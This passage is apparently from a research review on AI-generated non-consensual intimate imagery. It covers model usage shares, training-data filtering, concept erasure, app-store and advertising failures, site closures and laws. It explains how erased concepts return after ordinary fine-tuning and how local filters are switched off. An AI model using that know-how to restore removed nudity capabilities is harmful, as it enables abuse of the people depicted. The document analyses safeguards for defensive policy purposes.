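| Wan 2.x | 16%, 40% | 41%, 62% | 91%, 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24%, 46% | 9%, 8% | No figure |
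| HunyuanVideo | 9%, 6% | 24%, 16% | 3%, 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11%, under 1% | 3%, 6% | 6%, 1% |

The description fits Wan better than the other three models, each of which has a larger share of the sexual results than of the non-sexual results in only one column. Wan was used for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, which is its most striking figure but also the weakest evidence, because it was used for 91% of the other videos too. People making sexual videos chose it at almost the same rate as everyone else. The gap on Reddit is much wider, but it comes from searches for words such as "Wan", and a post can mention a model without anyone having used it.

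For a release decision, Wan's total share of sexual videos may matter more than whether that share is disproportionate, because the people shown are harmed regardless of what else the model is used to make. Wan's 91% share of the site's other videos weakens the suggestion that it is unusually suited to sexual content. But its share of sexual videos was not well below that figure, as it should have been if its developer, Alibaba, had filtered the training data effectively.

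These counts also cover sexual content in general rather than NCII specifically. Kamachee and colleagues avoided searching for NCII for legal and ethical reasons and assumed that models popular for sexual content would also be popular for NCII. *From Celebrities to Anyone* examines NCII directly and finds that, on the 4chan board it covers, about two-thirds of the videos were made with Wan and 7% with HunyuanVideo, the second most used model. The counts of sexual content therefore identified the most used model correctly but overstated its lead.

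Among still images on that board, the Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42% and Flux, a newer open-weight model, for 15%. These figures leave out photos in which someone had replaced only the clothed part of the body, because the detection software couldn't reliably identify the model used. Nudify apps typically make this kind of picture, so the models these apps use remain largely unknown.

Counts like these also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video generator, a closed model, accounted for a smaller share of sexual discussion on Reddit than of non-sexual discussion, but weeks later Grok was producing millions of sexualised images.

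### Filtering the training data

A developer can filter sexual images out of the training data by using software to score each picture for nudity and discarding those above a chosen threshold. A model trained on few images of naked bodies will generate them badly.

Stable Diffusion's history is the closest thing to an experiment on filtering training data before release. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, and Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that were adapted from each version.

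| Version | Sexual images in training data | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (August to October 2022) | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | Filtered | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not reported | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates the filter's effect, because hardly anyone adapted version 2 for other purposes either. The figures in the last column imply that people had made about 76,000 non-sexual models from version 1 and about 930 from version 2. That is a drop of 98.8%, compared with 99.5% for sexual models. The last column is a fairer measure of the filter, and its figure fell by more than half.

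The filter may have made version 2 unpopular. One Reddit user said that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content, though others complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Either way, people who wanted sexual images could stay with version 1, much as British car thieves turned to older cars without steering locks. Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images for SDXL. The company hasn't confirmed this, but a developer risks losing users if it filters and its competitors don't.

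Filtering the training data stops someone who downloads the unmodified model and types a request. It also makes more work for people who adapt models, because they have to add a capability the model lacks instead of bringing out one it already has, though they can always do this with enough fine-tuning. Filtering doesn't stop the customers of an app whose operator has already retrained the model.

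Another reason to filter training data, besides preventing misuse, is that web data contain nude images of people who never agreed to their use. Mistakes in the data are also hard to undo. The dataset behind the first Stable Diffusion models came out in March 2022, and researchers found child abuse images in it in December 2023. Its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original.

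### Removing a concept after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove specific things a trained model has learned. These methods are usually called concept erasure or unlearning.

In one common method, the developer gets two predictions from the original model of which noise to remove, one with the unwanted concept as the prompt and one with no prompt. The difference between them is the push that the concept gives to the picture. The developer then trains the model to push the other way whenever the concept comes up. The prediction it should learn to make is

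*p*₀ − λ(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the prediction without a prompt, *p*₁ is the prediction with the concept, and λ sets how strongly to steer away from it.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept erasure lasts. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion using seven methods, including one they introduced. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on four photos of a dog, an ordinary thing for a user to do. Nudity was one of the erased concepts, but the main results are for guns.

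After erasure with ESD, an established method, the attack success rate for guns was 2%. Fine-tuning on images of a dog with DreamBooth raised it to 24%. In a harder test, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back, fine-tuning raised the rate from 20% to 51%, and to 60% when it used a LoRA adapter instead.

Fine-tuning a model on pictures of a dog can restore its ability to generate guns after that concept has been erased, probably because erasure leaves much of what the model has learned in place and mainly blocks access to it. Li and colleagues studied the model's attention heads, small units that help link the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. They found that some heads barely change during ordinary fine-tuning, but tend to return towards their original state if erasure has altered them.

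Their own method leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes the changes elsewhere. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, the basic rate rose from 0% to 6% with this method and from 0% to 34% when they didn't protect any heads. The basic rates all move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so 6% is probably three images.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same problem with Van Gogh's style, which came back after fine-tuning on unrelated data. During fine-tuning, its method blocks the updates most likely to restore the concept. A company could build this into its own fine-tuning service, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded copy could presumably leave it out.

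Some tests probably make erasure look better than it is. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) shows that tests starting from the same random noise every time can miss starting points from which the erased concept returns. Ordinary users normally get new noise for each image, so a developer should test with many starting points.

Erasure is therefore a reasonable defence against a curious person who downloads a model and prompts it for a nude, but a hobbyist could undo it by accident while fine-tuning the model to draw a pet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind, including theirs, is guaranteed to withstand someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

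### Making retraining harder

Some newer methods are also designed to resist deliberate retraining. During training, the developer imitates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until that fine-tuning makes little progress. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images but still let the model learn from harmless ones.

At one second per step, 2,500 steps would take about 42 minutes. That might deter a hobbyist with a slow computer, but it would hardly deter an app operator who expects thousands of customers. A supplier also has to succeed only once, because everyone else can then download the result. Most of this research is on still images, so the protection may be weaker or stronger for video.

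A related idea could help people who add invisible noise to their photos before posting them. The noise is meant to disrupt image models, but developers have not designed those models to support this protection. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) proposes that developers train models to block unauthorised use of protected photos, even after someone modifies the weights. How to make this work with all the different protection tools is still an open question.

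### Built-in filters

A built-in filter that checks the prompt or the finished picture gives almost no lasting protection, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch it off.

A default nudity filter is still worth including with an open-weight model. Many people never change default settings, and the filter also spares users nude images they didn't ask for. An honest company that builds a service on the model can keep the filter on instead of writing its own. But a developer shouldn't count the filter as a safeguard against suppliers or anyone willing to follow a guide to disabling it.

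### What developers say they did

Kamachee and colleagues also read what the developers of the ten video models had published about safeguards. Alibaba's report on Wan covers data filtering in a single sentence. Nvidia described testing its Cosmos models for sexual content and child sexual abuse material. The developers of CogVideoX said by email that they had filtered data and run tests, but didn't explain how.

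None of the ten developers mentioned testing what happens when somebody fine-tunes the model on sexual images, or removing concepts after training. Five of the ten licences prohibited NCII. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and only the CogVideoX team replied.

They read only English documents, although several of the developers are Chinese, and a company may do more than it reports. Stability AI's disclosures about its still-image models have been similarly uneven. It described the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 when it released the model, but its technical report on SDXL gave no details about sexual images in the training data. Part of the problem is that companies expose themselves to more criticism when they publish more about safety.

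None of the ten mentioned a staged release either. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, watches how people misuse it, fixes what it can and only then decides whether to publish the weights. A large company can afford this more easily than a university. The developer also learns more about casual offenders than about suppliers, who may wait for the weights.

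### The sites that host adapted models

Both the developer and the sites that host adapted models affect how easy a model is to misuse. Most people find adapted models on a few large sites, which choose what to accept.

Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai and Hugging Face mainly judged what visitors could see on a model's page. Until 2025, an uploader could therefore offer a model made to depict a real woman without strictly breaking the rules, as long as the example pictures showed her clothed.

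In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce real people. Users then organised to save the deleted models and uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the ban also couldn't remove copies on people's own computers. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that Hugging Face left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

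About one in seven of the roughly 34,000 models of real people that Civitai had hosted reappeared on Hugging Face, and more survived elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that nearly all the sexual models shared on the 4chan board it studied came from a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models on that archive at least once.

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, adapters and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025 in the 4chan discussion they followed. They suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai because of the ban. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban took effect, so there is no earlier level for comparison. A rise two months later could also have other causes.

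In a paraphrased comment from July, a user complained that people had to make their own private adapters since the ban, and that none could be found for two particular celebrities. This is only one person's complaint, but it suggests that the ban made some images harder to get even though thousands of models survived.

The ban probably protects celebrities much more than classmates. Few people would search Civitai for an adapter of a classmate, and a nudify app or a video model needs only one photo. The 4chan data fit this. SDXL made 36% of the images of celebrities but only 18% of the images of other people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes the difference to the many ready-made celebrity adapters for SDXL.

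To protect private people, a hosting site would need to act on models that undress anyone. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with such models and got over 29,000 results. One of the terms was "realistic", so many of the results may be harmless. A site could start with models whose names or descriptions openly advertise undressing, since these are much easier to identify than models that are capable of it but don't advertise it.

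### Does one more model make a difference?

Developers who want to publish weights can point out that capable models are already public. If Wan can make a sexual video from a holiday photo, an equally capable model gives offenders nothing new. In the harm formula, friction on the easiest route stays the same, and so does expected harm.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They compare NCII with online piracy, where determined people can always find a free copy. In research they cite, legal sales rose 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated material. They expect obstacles to matter even more for NCII because many offenders are teenagers with little skill.

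The comparison with film piracy supports making existing tools harder to find, but it is less useful for deciding whether to publish another tool of the same quality. The two cases also differ in that a person who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no lawful substitute and might look harder.

The developers' argument is sound if the new model is no easier, cheaper or better for this purpose than what people already have, but new models usually improve on old ones. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, SDXL runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while Wan 2.1 needs 24 GB, which many people don't have. A model as good as Wan that needed only 8 GB would let far more people make these videos at home. It would also cut app operators' costs, and they might then offer free video samples, as they now do with still images.

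Small improvements also add up. Suppose setting up a model takes two hours, and each of five new releases cuts the time by 30%. Each developer can say its model made only a modest difference, but after the fifth release the setup takes about 20 minutes. A developer should therefore compare its model with what was available a year or two ago as well as with last month's best.

Recent figures on child sexual abuse material suggest that a new capability matters even when older tools are public. The Internet Watch Foundation reported finding 26,362% more realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The percentage is so large because the foundation found very few in 2024, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Still, offenders could download image generators from 2022 onward, and the surge in videos came only when good video models appeared.

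Competitors' plans also matter. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model next month, withholding a model delays access to its capabilities by a month at most. But developers usually can't be certain, and each may be using the others' expected releases to excuse its own.

### What lawful users would lose

Open-weight models have benefits that a threat model for NCII leaves out. They let people use AI without depending on a few large companies, and let outsiders study how models work. Much research on safeguards also depends on open-weight models. Li and colleagues, for example, could test erasure only because they had a model they could modify.

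Open-weight models also give people privacy. One person told Mink and colleagues that privacy was the main concern for many friends who ran models at home. Privacy matters most for people with stigmatised sexual interests or in countries with strict laws on sexual material, but it also hides someone who is making sexual fakes of a neighbour.

Filtering out nudity also stops a model from making lawful nude images. Of the 28 people in Mink and colleagues' study, 16 had built their own set-ups for making images, often with open-weight models. A disabled artist who makes work about sexuality had relied on volunteers and could now work alone. Others used sexual images as references for drawing, or made pictures that suited specific tastes and that they had struggled to find elsewhere. One found it easier to make images of trans people that weren't degrading. Mink and colleagues also cite earlier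 research in which queer artists found that safety measures restricted their work.

Two sex workers in the study wanted AI pictures of themselves, partly to save the cost of a photographer, but the tools couldn't depict them accurately. A ban on real people's likenesses would also block consensual uses like theirs. Unlike a downloaded model, a hosted service could allow these uses by checking that the person in the photo is the account holder.

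The study's participants were enthusiasts who mostly spoke well of their hobby, and the study doesn't show how many people use AI this way. But a developer should still weigh the legitimate interest of those who don't make NCII.

A nudity filter separates people by skill more than by purpose. The enthusiasts could retrain a filtered model or download someone else's version, as suppliers of NCII do. Beginners lose access, whether they are curious artists or bored teenagers. The artists could use a hosted service that lets adults make sexual images of invented people but doesn't accept photos of strangers. They would give up some privacy and probably pay a fee. That seems a fair tradeoff if the alternative is a model that can make nude images of anyone, though people who live where such services are illegal would lose more.

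### Questions to answer before release

A developer should write down its answers to these questions before it publishes any weights, because it can't act on a better answer afterwards.

- **What can a person with one photo and no technical skill do today, and what could they do with this model?** The comparison should cover price, hardware, setup time and the quality of the result.
- **How much work does it take to restore what the developer removed?** The developer should measure this in hours and in the cost of equipment. It should test both deliberate retraining and harmless fine-tuning, after taking legal advice, since building a model that makes intimate deepfakes can be a crime in the UK.
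- **Does the release need to include photo editing or video made from a photo?** Publishing only the version that works from text would leave suppliers with more to build, though they could probably manage it in time.
- **What did people try to do while the model was available only as a hosted service?** The developer should decide in advance how much misuse would make it keep the weights private.
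- **Which sites will host adapted versions, and how quickly do they remove abusive ones?** A developer can ask them before the release and name someone to handle reports.
- **Who needs the model to depict nudity, and could they use a hosted service instead?** Artists and sex workers can answer this better than a safety team can.
- **What will the developer publish about its safeguards?** Outsiders need to know how it filtered the data and what the filter missed if they are to learn why one model attracts more abuse than another.
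- **Would the developer still release the model if a free nudify app built on it appeared a month later?** If the answer is no, it needs a good reason to think that nobody will build one.

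## Whether blocking tools, closing sites and criminal law reduce offending

Developers can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and operators will keep building tools from them. Other companies and governments can still make those tools harder to reach, close the sites where offenders gather, or punish people who make the images. Most of the evidence on whether these measures work comes from studies of operators and forums, and very little from casual offenders.

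### Finding a tool in an app store

Apple and Google both ban nudify apps from their app stores. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, tested whether the bans keep such apps away from a child. The group created two Apple and two Google accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls on one account in each store. Its researchers tried 14 search terms in each store, downloaded the first 15 apps from each search, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They found 135 apps that would undress the woman pictured, put her face on a naked body or place her in a pornographic video.

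Both stores blocked the most obvious terms, such as "nudify", but most of the other terms were ordinary phrases for photo and video editing. Both also showed adverts for nudify apps to the boy's accounts.

Parental controls reduced the number of nudify apps that teen accounts could download but did not block them all. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report on the study, says that the restricted accounts could still download 24 of the apps from Apple and 51 from Google. The researchers had set these accounts to require a parent's approval for every download. But the stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions, so a parent would have seen an app rated as suitable for a 13-year-old.

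According to the Tech Transparency Project, people have downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times, and the apps have earned $3.9 billion. Those totals include harmless uses, such as making a birthday video, and nobody knows what share of users undressed anyone in an image. Some of these apps may only lack a safeguard that a responsible developer could add, while others exist to undress people in images and should be removed.

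Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that 85 websites built to sell fake nudes together earned up to $36 million a year. WIRED's article on the same analysis reported that the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. At the top estimate, they earned $3 million a month, or about 16 cents per visitor. If every customer paid the $16 monthly subscription that some sites charge, there would be about 190,000 customers, or 1% of visitors.

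Many of the other 99% may have given up when they saw the price. But some used free samples, and anyone who tried three sites counts as three visitors, so the figure doesn't measure how many people a fee stops.

### Apps that change after the store has checked them

Some developers hide what their app does until the store has approved it. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an investigation by WIRED and the research group AI Forensics that found a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. Once installed, an app contacted its developer's server, and the reply determined whether the user saw the harmless features or a deepfake generator. Users seemed more likely to get the generator if they arrived from a sexually explicit advert on one of Meta's platforms.

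According to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), AI Forensics found records of 444 apps, but only 27 were available on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on 11 September 2026. The larger figure is therefore a cumulative count that includes apps no longer available. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it the web domains involved, and Google had already removed most of the apps before WIRED asked.

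Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the content the apps loaded from the web. That account is fair, but it shows why a single review isn't enough. A store could test apps again after approval and open them through their adverts, as customers do. It could also trace the servers and developers that several apps share, because an operator with dozens of apps can keep operating after losing one.

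In October, Apple added rules against apps that generate NCII and apps with hidden features. But removing an app from a store doesn't remove it from phones. The apps that the Tech Transparency Project had downloaded kept working after the stores took them down.

### Advertising to people who weren't looking

An advert can turn someone who has never thought of making a fake nude into a customer. Blocking adverts therefore lowers *t*, the share of people in the harm formula who try at all, whereas blocking a tool raises the friction *f*. This makes blocking adverts an unusually good way to intervene against casual offenders.

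In January 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* described one site that relied on Instagram adverts for most of its visitors. When Meta removed the adverts and the pages behind them, the operator set up new pages with AI-generated profile pictures and advertised new web addresses that led to the same site.

Meta promised a crackdown on adverts for AI nudifiers in June 2025, but Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 of them for the whole of 2025. Some led to services that didn't deliver any nudes, so a few would-be offenders presumably paid without receiving an image.

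The next year's count, in Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, includes 5,909 adverts for domains or publishers that the outlet had already reported to Meta. Blocking all of those domains and publishers would have stopped about half of the adverts, though some operators would have come back under new names. AI Forensics searched for adverts that fitted the pattern of the disguised apps and found far more, over 84,000 since January 2026. None of these counts shows how many people clicked on an advert and then made an image.

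According to 林, Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and similar assets linked to the network and had stopped 209 apps from advertising. If both numbers describe the same operators, the apps averaged more than 50 accounts or similar assets each, so closing accounts one by one would achieve little.

Agencies that place adverts for many clients are fewer and easier to find. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project linked 210 Facebook pages to one Chinese agency, GatherOne, and that 43 of these pages ran more than 7,600 adverts for apps built to make NCII. GatherOne said it would stop opening accounts for nudify and face-swap services, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026), but the Tech Transparency Project found that accounts already in the network were still advertising.

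The adverts themselves can also be abusive. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that another investigation by the same watchdog found 332 adverts containing child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms, with some adverts using photos of real children.

Blocking all advertising for nudify tools would still miss people who already know where to find them. The Daily Herald reports that Steel, who surveyed American teenagers about the tools, said many teenagers reach them through messaging apps or go straight to the websites.

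### Hosting, sign-in, payment and search

Nudify websites need other companies' services. Mantzarlis examined 85 of these sites. Based on their code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let people sign in through Google. Some took card payments through firms such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary.

A casual offender depends on some of these services more than others. If Google withdraws its sign-in button, the user has to type an email address and a password, which takes a minute. If the host withdraws, nobody can use the site until the operator finds another host. If the card companies withdraw, the site stays up, but the user has to work out how to buy cryptocurrency.

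Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite several studies in which websites that lost payment services switched to cryptocurrency or obscure providers, and conclude that cutting off payment services has had limited effect. This is good evidence that operators adapt. But a site that survives on cryptocurrency can still lose 15-year-olds who have only a debit card, so counting the sites that stay open isn't enough to tell whether offending fell.

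Search engines can hide a tool from people who don't know its name, but they can also lead people to a tool when they were looking for something else. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a German policy group searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. For 22 members, the group found "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's portrait, biography or social media accounts.

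Google's index also kept results from sites that no longer existed. One site that authorities seized in June 2026 still came up in searches for ten members nearly four months later. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines drop all results for seized domains. That would spare victims some humiliating search results, but it wouldn't make misuse much harder because the links no longer work. Removing gateway pages would hinder misuse more. The researchers searched only within their 200 sites, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary search for a politician brings up such a page.

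### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing NCII. MrDeepFakes, then one of the largest sites for synthetic NCII, shut down a week later and said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites, using 48 weeks of data from November 2024 to September 2025.

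Site A is a large forum with a section for deepfakes, which only registered users can see. Site B is an older image-sharing site where users label what they post. The researchers withheld both names to avoid sending the sites visitors. The third site was 4chan, where they followed the board for adult requests. Of the 1,000 opening posts they sampled there, 86% asked for synthetic NCII, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

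Simply comparing activity before and after the closure would be misleading, because all three sites might have been growing anyway. The researchers instead used a method called synthetic control. They combined sections of the same site devoted to other kinds of pornography, in the proportions that best matched the deepfake section's weekly activity before the closure. They then used this combination to estimate how active the deepfake section would have been without the closure.

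Suppose a mixture of 70% of one section and 30% of another closely matched the deepfake section until April. If the mixture then predicts 1,000 posts a week and the deepfake section gets 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts a week.

To check whether chance could explain a gap like this, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it were the one affected. The last column of the table shows the real result's rank among them all, with the most unusual first.

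| Site and section | Measure | Average change per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, "fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
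| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The increases on site A and 4chan equal about 47% and 32% of the average weekly posts in those sections over the whole study, compared with 11% for AI-generated posts on site B. Posting did not clearly fall in any section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

The finding that activity didn't fall on these sites is well supported, but the reason is less certain. On site A the increase began in mid-March, weeks before the vote and the closure. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on 16 March. Better tools are another possible cause. The video model Wan came out in late February 2025, and a good new model would increase posts in a deepfake section without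 affecting sections for ordinary pornography. Synthetic control can't separate the effect of a new model from the effect of the closure.

The size of MrDeepFakes also suggests that displacement doesn't fully explain the growth at other sites. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes. Even if users had made them all within five years, that would be fewer than 200 a week, while site A alone gained 737 a week. People leaving MrDeepFakes could account for all of that gain only if they posted far more often on site A, or if MrDeepFakes had grown enormously in its last year and a half.

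The evidence from the other two sites has different weaknesses. Site B's "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of invented people, and its "fakes" label, which is closer to synthetic NCII, showed no clear change. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the effect of its return overlaps with the period after the vote. Ranking first among only ten sections there would also happen by chance one time in ten.

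The study's main limitation is that it covers people who post on forums about sexual fakes, not those who only view them. Some of these posters must be the committed hobbyists and suppliers whom small obstacles are least likely to stop. MrDeepFakes was easy to find through a search engine, and someone who used to look at it out of curiosity may never have found a section that site A shows only to registered users. The study also didn't measure nudify apps, which a pupil would use instead of a forum. The data end more than seven months before platforms had to comply with the new American law's removal duties, and the researchers saw no sign that the three sites were taking images down.

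Something similar happened after the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research showing that two large sites for sex adverts closed within weeks, and that the number of adverts on offshore sites then rose. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. Anyone who closes a large site should therefore expect its most active users to look for another, and should watch the likely destinations before and after the closure.

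### What the law bans

Laws on synthetic NCII can punish sharing an image, making one or supplying the tool. Unlike a ban on sharing, a ban on making images covers someone who keeps them to himself, but it doesn't cover the business that sold him the tool. The table lists the main European and British laws on making images and supplying tools, with examples from two American states.

| Law | What it covers | Start date |
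|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Offering a nudify tool, or an AI system without adequate safeguards against this use; using AI to make such images, probably excluding private use | 2 December 2026 |
| EU directive on violence against women (2024) | Making a sexual deepfake and then making it accessible to the public, if serious harm is likely | Countries must have national laws by 14 June 2027 |
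| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, England and Wales | Creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to | February 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, UK | Making or supplying a generator of intimate deepfakes | Passed in 2026 |
| Texas deepfake law | Producing or distributing a sexual deepfake without consent | 1 September 2023 for videos, 1 September 2025 for still images |
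| California's AB 621 | Civil claims against people who run deepfake pornography services or knowingly help them | 1 January 2026 |

The EU's ban on tools is the broadest. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It applies to a company if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards.

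Many of the 135 apps that undressed an invented woman for the Tech Transparency Project would probably fall into the second category if their developers offered them in the EU. But the ban excludes pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so most of the bikini edits that Grok made in January would still be legal under this rule.

The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer who removes nudity from a model may not be breaking the rule if someone else then retrains it, because retraining could count as significant technical modification. But loading a ready-made LoRA adapter takes a minute, and it is unclear from the law whether that counts as significant. European Commission guidelines might settle such questions. A draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

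The AI Act's ban on using AI to make these images probably won't apply to most casual offenders. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces a clause that exempts individuals from the Act's duties on users when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". A pupil who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo would seem to be exempt, so his punishment would depend on national criminal law.

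A company that breaks the EU ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That should worry a company with offices in Europe, but it may not worry an anonymous operator outside the EU, whom a regulator would first have to identify. Shultz and colleagues therefore want legal duties for app stores, hosts, payment providers and the companies that register web addresses.

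Under California law, a company that supplies a service a deepfake pornography site needs to operate can be presumed to be knowingly helping the site if the company doesn't stop within 30 days of receiving evidence. Victims and prosecutors who can't find a site's operator may still be able to find the company that hosts it.

### Do these laws deter anyone?

It is too early to judge the EU ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, or the offence of creating an intimate deepfake in England and Wales, which is less than a year old.

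Decades of research on other crimes suggest that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. For private use of a nudify tool, that chance is very small. If the UK survey rate of 6.1% is correct, about 3.3 million adults have offended. If police charged a hypothetical 1,000 people a year, an offender's annual risk of being charged would be about one in 3,300. Even if careless answers had inflated the survey rate tenfold, the risk would be only about one in 330. Someone who sends the image to a group chat of people who know his name runs a much higher risk than these averages.

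Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that for many users of the sites they studied, "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". They infer this awareness mainly from the timing of activity and didn't ask anyone about it. Site B provides better evidence that people in these communities know about the law. Its administrators said they would follow British age-check rules but encouraged users to hide their location with a VPN.

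A law can't deter someone who has never heard of it, and the interviews by Mortreux and colleagues and Crest Advisory's survey both suggest that many people don't know about this one. Publicity might therefore help, though it wouldn't be enough for everyone. It apparently helped with the man who stopped collecting nudes after hearing that he could be arrested.

The law may do more to deter the companies that offenders rely on than to deter offenders themselves. An unnamed provider dropped MrDeepFakes a week after the House vote, though nobody has confirmed that the vote was the reason. Civitai banned models of real people partly because of new laws. Hosts and card companies can be found and fined, they have lawyers who read new legislation, and dropping one nudify site costs them almost nothing.

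### Warnings at the moment of the attempt

A warning message can reach people when they need to know the law. A search engine could show one to people who search for a nudify tool, and a chatbot could add one when it refuses to undress a photo. Nudify sites won't warn their own customers, so the message has to appear before people reach them.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite *Think Twice Before You Search*, a 2025 report by Thakur and Rao on how to design messages that discourage people from searching for NCII. Researchers can only tell whether a message changes behaviour by observing what people do after they see it, and the closest such tests concern related offences.

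In one experiment, the Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard and his colleagues advertised a fake site online that offered pornography of women who looked barely 18. People who saw a warning after clicking on the advert were less likely to try to enter the site than those who saw none, and messages about legal risk seemed to work better than messages about harm. In a later experiment, the fake site was for sharing sexual images of women, and warnings again reduced the number of men who tried to enter.

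A larger trial ran on Pornhub's British site from 2022 to 2023. People whose searches suggested they wanted sexual images of children saw a warning and a chatbot that offered help. In 82% of the sessions that triggered the warning once, the person didn't appear to search for such images again. But the trial had no comparison group, and some people might have stopped after one search anyway. In both the trial and the experiments, someone who went to look on another site would also have counted as a success.

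These results give reason to hope that deterrence can work on curious experimenters and people who want to make their friends laugh, many of whom don't know they are about to commit a crime. There is less reason to think it would work on an angry ex-partner. Legal warnings also seemed to work better than appeals to harm, which matters because Flynn and colleagues found that offenders often accept that this abuse is harmful but make an exception for themselves.

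A legal warning has to be accurate where the reader lives. In England, a search engine can show a warning that creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent is a crime. In much of the US, the warning may be able to cover only sharing such an image, unless the person shown is a child. A warning only about sharing could reassure a man who plans to keep the image to himself, so a different warning might suit him better, such as one that names the excuse he is about to use.

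A company that runs an image tool could test this cheaply by randomly assigning users whose requests it refuses to see a plain refusal, a legal warning or a message about excuses, then comparing how many in each group try again within a week. A search engine could run the same test and also track whether people go on to search for another tool, which would give researchers one of the first direct measurements of displacement among casual offenders. Both companies should also check for harm, since some people told Mink and colleagues that a safety filter first made them curious.

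## Removing images once they are shared

Warnings and refusals apply before an image exists. Once an offender has shared one, the victim's main recourse is to have it removed. But platforms rarely remove an image until somebody reports it, and many victims never do.

### Finding out and deciding whether to report

A victim may find the image by searching for her own name, or hear about it from a friend or a stranger. If the offender sent it only to a group chat she isn't in, she may never hear of it.

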